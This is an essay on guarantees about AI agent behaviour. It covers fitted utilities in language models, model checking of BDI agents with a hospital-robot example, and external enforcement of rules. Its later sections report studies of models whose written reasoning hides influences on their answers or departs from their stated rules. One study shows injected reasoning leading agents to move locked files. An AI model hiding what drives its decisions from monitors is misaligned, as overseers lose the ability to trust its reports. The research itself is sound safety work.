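Nobody writes a utility function into a large language model, so researchers have looked for one in its answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a sum of money or a change in the world, and asked which they preferred. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, then fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

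P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. If the utility of x is on average 1 point higher than that of y, and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more decisive and more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair. The utilities of gambles were closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes in more capable models. In response to open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

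This is good evidence of consistent patterns in the answers, but weaker evidence on whether the models use a utility when they act. The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from activity inside the models, which suggests that the models contain some of this information. But information that an observer can extract from a network may not affect its choices. With a figure of just over 60% in open-ended questions, the fitted utilities also leave many choices unexplained.

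Some of the most widely discussed results were exchange rates between lives. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined how strongly such findings depend on the form of the question. When they allowed GPT-4o to give a neutral answer to such questions, it mostly did. The large differences between countries therefore seem to come partly from forcing the model to choose.

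Forced choices also hide incomplete preferences. A model with no preference between two outcomes still has to print A or B. If it picks whichever comes first, averaging over both orders gives 50%, and the fitted model assigns the outcomes equal value. Researchers could test whether the model considers them equally good by improving one slightly. If it does, it should now favour the improved one, but a model that can't compare them might remain evenly split, like the scheduler choosing between B and either A or C.

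In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck used a different method and found much less coherence. They offered eight models trade-offs involving things such as shutdown, deletion, restrictions on their abilities and free time, and varied the stakes. An agent with stable preferences should switch from one choice to the other once the stakes are high enough. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, 23 showed a statistically significant relationship between the stakes and the choice, but only five showed what the researchers considered meaningful coherence. In 26, they detected no trade-off.

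The two sets of results are compatible. A model can rank familiar outcomes consistently because its training text contains many human judgements about them, but still have no settled way to weigh unusual ones. Both studies used models that are more than a year old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. They also measured answers to hypothetical questions, so a designer who wants to know how an agent trades off cost against delay should vary the cost and delay in its actual work.

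### Standards for a role

Even a coherent utility function might be the wrong thing to give an agent. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise the common view that an AI system should satisfy human preferences, as represented by a utility function. They argue that preferences leave out the reasons behind people's choices, and that some human values may have no common measure. They also deny that rationality requires an agent to maximise expected utility. Adding up many people's preferences also raises the problem of whose preferences count and by how much.

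They propose instead that AI systems meet standards suited to each system's social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For a factory scheduler, the sales and production managers might agree that no customer waits more than three days past the promised date, that nobody moves a job once work on it has begun, and that idle time matters only after those two standards are met. They could agree on this without either manager accepting the other's weights.

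The managers would still have to bargain over the three days, and a machine failure could make it impossible to keep both promises. They would then need an order of priority, a rate of exchange or a person to decide. Negotiated standards let the managers settle the cases they can foresee without first agreeing on a number for everything, but they do not remove the conflict that Thomason described. Designers can still use utilities within the standards, for example to choose the cheapest schedule that meets them.

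## What can be guaranteed about behaviour

Managers who agree on standards for a factory scheduler also need to know whether it will meet them. A designer might be able to guarantee that an agent's choices are consistent, that its policy is optimal for a particular model, that its losses stay below some limit, or that its procedure has a particular property. These guarantees depend on different assumptions and rule out different failures.

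Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a hospital. The shortest route takes four minutes and goes through a corridor that sometimes closes for repairs. A detour takes ten minutes. The robot must never enter the corridor while it is closed.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | How the robot can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent choices | Its preferences satisfy the axioms | It prefers the corridor every time, open or closed |
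| Optimal policy | The model and rewards are right, and the solution is exact | The model leaves out the repairs |
| Limited loss | The standard of comparison is a good one, and the robot makes enough trips | It enters rarely, but with serious results |
| Verified procedure | The robot's beliefs are accurate, and it runs the program that the engineers checked | It stays out but never delivers the parcels |

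### Consistent, optimal and in the wrong corridor

Consistent preferences rule out certain combinations of choices, but they don't rule out any particular act. For example, a robot that always prefers the shorter of two routes has complete and transitive preferences, so nobody can run a money pump against it, but it will still drive into a closed corridor whenever the shorter route goes through one.

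To guarantee more, the designer can model the deliveries as an MDP and compute an optimal policy. Suppose the reward is 20 for a delivery, −1 for each minute, and −100 for entering the closed corridor. If the designer leaves the repairs out of the model, the corridor route is worth 16 and the detour 10, so the optimal policy uses the corridor even when it is closed.

Even with a correct model, the robot may enter a closed corridor. Suppose the corridor is closed 1% of the time, the robot can't tell until it is inside, and the penalty for entering a closed corridor is 100. The corridor route is then worth 16 − 0.01 × 100 = 15 and the detour is worth 10, so the optimal policy takes the corridor and finds it closed about once in every 100 trips. With a penalty of 1,000, the corridor route would be worth only 6 and the robot would take the detour. But for any finite penalty, the optimal policy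 takes the corridor if the probability of closure is low enough. To guarantee that the robot never enters a closed corridor, the designer has to block the action itself, not just penalise it heavily.

A limit on average loss also allows rare disasters. If the robot makes 999 perfect trips and enters the closed corridor once, with a loss of 100, its average loss is only about 0.1 per trip.

### Checking every run of a program

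Engineers can give a robot a rule, such as entering a corridor only if it believes the corridor is open. Testing shows whether the robot followed the rule in the situations the testers tried. In model checking, a separate program searches every possible run of a system for one that breaks a stated property.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, apply this method to BDI programs. They write properties in a logic with symbols for time and for the agent's attitudes. The robot's rule would be roughly:

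□ ( enters(corridor) → B open(corridor) )

An ordinary safety property has the form □¬bad, which means that at every moment, nothing bad is happening. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, which means that at every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. They think it is most important to establish that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

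The wording of the rule matters when the robot is unsure. According to de Silva and colleagues, many BDI languages treat an agent as believing that something is false if the agent has no record that it is true. If the robot has no information about the corridor, it will therefore treat the corridor as open if its rule checks for the belief "closed", but stay out if its rule checks for the belief "open".

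Dennis and colleagues use a checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which runs the agent's program on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try a different continuation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that engineers therefore check the code the agent will actually run, and that the check doesn't slow the agent down because it happens beforehand.

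Each time the agent acts, AJPF tries every combination of information that the agent could receive next, so it doesn't need a detailed simulation of the hospital. With three yes-or-no facts, such as whether the corridor is open, there are eight combinations after each action and about a billion sequences after ten actions. Many sequences leave the agent with the same beliefs, goals and plans, so the number of distinct states is usually much smaller.

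One of their cases is a satellite that must take up a position in a formation. Each thruster has two fuel lines, and the program switches lines if one breaks. The checker explored 33 states in ten seconds when no thruster could break, and 16,609 states in 1 hour, 18 minutes and 42 seconds when any of three could. It established that, if the planning and manoeuvring software works, the agent will eventually believe either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster.

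The program had already worked in simulation and on a physical test rig, but model checking exposed cases that its programmers had missed. For example, a thruster could break again after a successful repair, or news of a break could arrive after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases. This is good evidence that model checking finds errors that testing misses.

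To limit the number of states, however, Dennis and colleagues assumed that reasoning is instantaneous and that new information arrives only when the agent acts. The check therefore does not cover a run in which the hospital corridor closes while the robot is choosing a route. The same kind of delay in choosing prevents a slow program from carrying out the optimal rule.

### What verification costs

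In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) used AJPF to check software for vehicles that join and leave a convoy. They proved, for example, that a vehicle that never believes the convoy's leader has agreed never starts to change lane. Verifying a single agent took around 12 hours, and verifying the whole convoy with AJPF was infeasible.

The researchers therefore used AJPF to check each agent's decisions without regard to timing, and a second tool to check the timing of a simplified convoy with a leader and three followers. The second tool took less than three seconds per property and confirmed, for instance, that a vehicle completes the joining procedure within 50 to 90 seconds. But the researchers built the simplified model by hand and assumed that vehicles always adjust their spacing on time.

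Kamali and colleagues also left out procedures for handling delayed messages. Adding them made the agent too complex for AJPF to verify any property. Designers may therefore have to choose between verifying an agent and making it more capable.

### From beliefs to outcomes

The verified rule concerns the robot's beliefs and choices. To conclude anything about the corridor, the designer needs another premise:

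1. Whenever the robot enters the corridor, it believes the corridor is open.
2. Whenever the robot believes the corridor is open, it is open.
3. Therefore, the robot never enters the corridor while it is closed.

Model checking can establish that the robot never enters a corridor it believes is closed, but not that it never enters a closed corridor, which also depends on its sensors, the signs and the people who put up the signs. Suppose the robot comes to a closed corridor five times a day and misses one closure in 1,000. It will enter a closed corridor about once every 200 days without breaking its rule.

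Dennis and colleagues make such premises explicit. In a simple example, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person trapped in rubble. They verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. They then proved that it will find the person if its sensors and motors work and the person stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

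A belief can also come from the program itself. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) verified a BDI agent that stops an inspection robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. They proved that if the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. But the program adds the second belief as soon as it sends the stop signal, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed. They relied on further checks and physical tests to show that the robot actually stops.

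An agent can also satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. The hospital robot would never break its rule if it stayed at its charging point. The designer needs a second property, such as every parcel eventually arriving. Guaranteeing this requires more assumptions about the hospital. If the robot has no detour and the corridor never reopens, it can't both deliver the parcel and obey the rule. Even if the second property holds, there is no limit on how late a parcel can arrive. AJPF cannot express deadlines, so Benjumea and colleagues could prove only that the agent would believe it had stopped at some point, not how soon.

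### A limit on losses in the long run

Another approach is to prove that an agent will not do much worse than some standard, without predicting its individual acts. This is possible even for an agent that can't work out all the consequences of what it knows. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each.

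In every round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The set might contain every rule that a program can compute within a certain time. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
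- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall, Σ (promise − reward), must grow without limit over those tests.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a version of the problem that troubled Savage. In each round, the agent can take a sure amount x or receive the value of a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises x. The agent receives x whenever it follows this recommendation, so it can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, the ones it receives by following this hypothesis average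 about 0.5, which meets the promise, so its estimates must eventually reach about 0.5 too.

Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, its average reward has to match the larger of x and 0.5, so it must almost always take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure amount when x is above 0.5. If x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent earns 0.625 per round on average. It can learn to choose this way without ever computing a digit of π, though it may bet badly for a long time first.

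They also show how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids for the right to make the next decision. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks each round but whose total grows without limit, so a failed hypothesis can occasionally try again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

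Their main result about rewards is that if the agent can efficiently identify an option in every round that pays at least L, its average reward will be at least L in the long run. If the detour always pays 0.7, for example, the robot will eventually average at least 0.7.

This guarantee doesn't keep the robot out of the corridor, and may even require it to go in. Suppose that entering while the corridor is closed earns nothing, but one hypothesis always recommends it and promises 0.9. A robot that earns 0.7 and doesn't overestimate must reject this hypothesis infinitely often, so it must also test it infinitely often, though the tests can become very rare. In an example allowance from Oesterheld and colleagues, the first hypothesis on the list receives 1/n in round n. If each failed attempt uses up about 0.7, this allowance covers about 20 entries in the first million rounds and another 20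 by the trillionth. If the robot must never enter the closed corridor, the designer has to remove that option before the learning starts.

The theory also treats each decision separately. A robot that meets its conditions may choose a fast route that drains the battery, because the theory ignores the effect on later deliveries. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so an agent can satisfy it and still make any finite number of mistakes. Asymptotic bounded optimality has a similar weakness, although its limit concerns the complexity of the environment rather than the number of decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents need only behave reasonably in the long run, but they can construct these agents in general, which is hard to do for bounded-optimal programs.

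A more common way to limit losses is to limit regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what a better policy would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this measure because it depends on the rewards of options the agent didn't take. In their example, an agent chooses between 0.5 for certain and a prize worth 1 if the agent's program declines it and 0 if the program accepts it. Their theory recommends taking the 0.5. An agent that always does so has a regret of 0.5 each time, even though it could never have collected the 1.

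### Judging an agent by what it knew

An agent that occasionally enters the corridor may have done nothing wrong. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) suggests that an agent's decisions may have to be judged by whether they were reasonable given the information, time and resources it had.

Suppose one robot checks the hospital's list of closures, finds that the corridor is open, and enters just as a worker closes it. Another robot never checks the list but happens to arrive when the corridor is open. The first robot made the better decision but got the worse result. Conventional software tests compare outputs with a specification, so they would fail the first robot and pass the second. Foster's standard would do the opposite, much like Simon's idea of procedural rationality. It would also help an engineer find the fault, which in the first case is the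 delay in updating the hospital's list.

One objection is that this excuses poor design. If the designer never connects the robot to the list of closures, entering a closed corridor may be reasonable given what the robot knows. The less information and computing time a robot has, the easier it is to call its behaviour correct. Bounded optimality faces a similar objection, since the best program for a very slow machine may still control a robot badly.

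One can reply that the standard also applies to the designer. Connecting the robot to the list might take an afternoon, and a designer who knew about the repairs and didn't connect it decided unreasonably. This reply correctly blames the designer, but it doesn't protect anyone in the corridor. The objection therefore succeeds if resource-relative correctness is the only test a system has to pass.

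Foster also proposes a safety envelope, a set of states that the agent must stay within whatever its goal. Under this limit, a robot that lacks information about a corridor must treat it as closed. The designer therefore can't make an unsafe robot acceptable by leaving out a sensor, although the robot may become less useful.

It is still hard to say what counts as reasonable. One could compare the robot with the best known program with the same information and time, or set a minimum share of parcels it must deliver. Whoever sets the standard should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise they can lower it until the robot passes, just as a psychologist can choose the penalty for thinking so that any behaviour looks optimal.

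### Does written reasoning guarantee anything?

Suppose a delivery robot controlled by a language model writes that the corridor is closed and that it will take the detour. However sound this reasoning seems, it guarantees the detour only if the text determines what the robot does. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer only through that reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applies a similar definition to driving. If someone changes the written plan from keeping in lane to turning right, the car's path must also turn right.

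Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested two links in this chain with poker-playing agents. The agents almost always carried out the decision they had written down. When they marked that decision with an explicit label, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a simple program extracted the decision from ordinary text instead, the apparent rate for Haiku and Gemini was 22–26%, because the reasoning often mentioned several possible actions.

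The link between the reasoning and the stated decision was weaker. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and correctly stated a rule to raise if that chance was above about 22%. It then decided to call, saying its hand was only marginal. Haiku misapplied its own rule in 13.9% of decisions, and in 6.8% when the prompt told it to apply the rule mechanically. Nearly all these errors were on the cautious side. Such caution might be harmless in a delivery robot, but the designer couldn't count on the same bias in another task.

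Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied a task much closer to the closed corridor. An agent had to move unlocked files into an archive without touching locked ones. From time to time, a message announced that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent had to work this out from the earlier messages. The researchers measured the share of attempts to move or delete a file that were aimed at a locked one:

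| Model | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.4–2.3% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4–4.8% | 15.2% |

The benefit depended on the content of the reasoning. Neither a row of dots of the same length nor an accurate table of which files were locked helped as much. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a different history, the agents often acted on it even though it contradicted the messages they had seen. They moved the locked file in 43 of 114 test pairs with one model and 41 of 104 with the other. This is good evidence that the reasoning text affects what these agents do, which is necessary for using it to control them.

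But an agent can follow its reasoning faithfully and still break the rule if the reasoning is wrong. In another test, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then received a message implying that it was now locked. Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of 75 cases when it acted without fresh reasoning, and in 21 of 75 when it reasoned first. In all 21, the agent concluded that the file was unlocked. A verified robot with a faulty sensor can make similar errors, but here the false belief came from the agent's own reasoning.

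A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Researchers test for this by adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints influenced 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it didn't acknowledge the hint anywhere. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the influence in about two thirds of cases.

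These results are compatible with those of Mouseli and Moayedi, because a hint can shape the reasoning without appearing in it, and the reasoning can then determine the answer. Most of the models were small or are now more than a year old, so current ones may do better. But an error rate measured on a sample is not a guarantee. AJPF can explore every run of a BDI agent because the agent's plans exist before it starts. A language model writes its reasoning as it goes, so there is no complete set of plans to check in advance. Reading the reasoning may still help a person or monitoring program catch mistakes before the agent acts.

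### Enforcing rules outside the model

Foster concludes that designers should use a small trusted program to block forbidden actions before they are carried out, rather than try to prove that an agent of this kind will never decide to take one. In the hospital, a language model could plan the route while a separate program compared each movement command with a map of closed areas. A file system that refuses to move locked files likewise makes an agent's attempts to move them harmless, however badly the agent reasons.

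Such a program is much easier to verify than a language model, because it only has to test a fixed condition. It doesn't have to predict what the agent would conclude after further thought, so the argument against a perfect filter doesn't apply to it. The guarantee holds only if the map is accurate and every motor command passes through the program.

Benjumea and colleagues built a system like this for inspecting nuclear sites, although the unverified part was a conventional navigation program rather than a language model. Their BDI agent checks for obstacles, and when it sends a stop signal, another program replaces all movement commands with a speed of zero. They proved that a simplified version of this program always replaces the commands when it receives the signal. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles around while the robot was working, and it stopped every time. But the navigation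 program and the BDI agent shared a computer and a distance sensor, so a single fault could have disabled both.

The stops also interfered with the robot's work. In simulation, the robot came too close to walls and other objects so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation program, and the safety agent still had to step in several times. They note that a stopped robot isn't always safe, since it may be next to a hazard. The hospital robot might stop in front of a fire door, or hold up an urgent blood sample outside the closed corridor. Its designer therefore has to specify what happens after a stop. The robot could try the detour first and call a porter if it is still waiting after five minutes. That would limit the delay as long as a porter is on duty.
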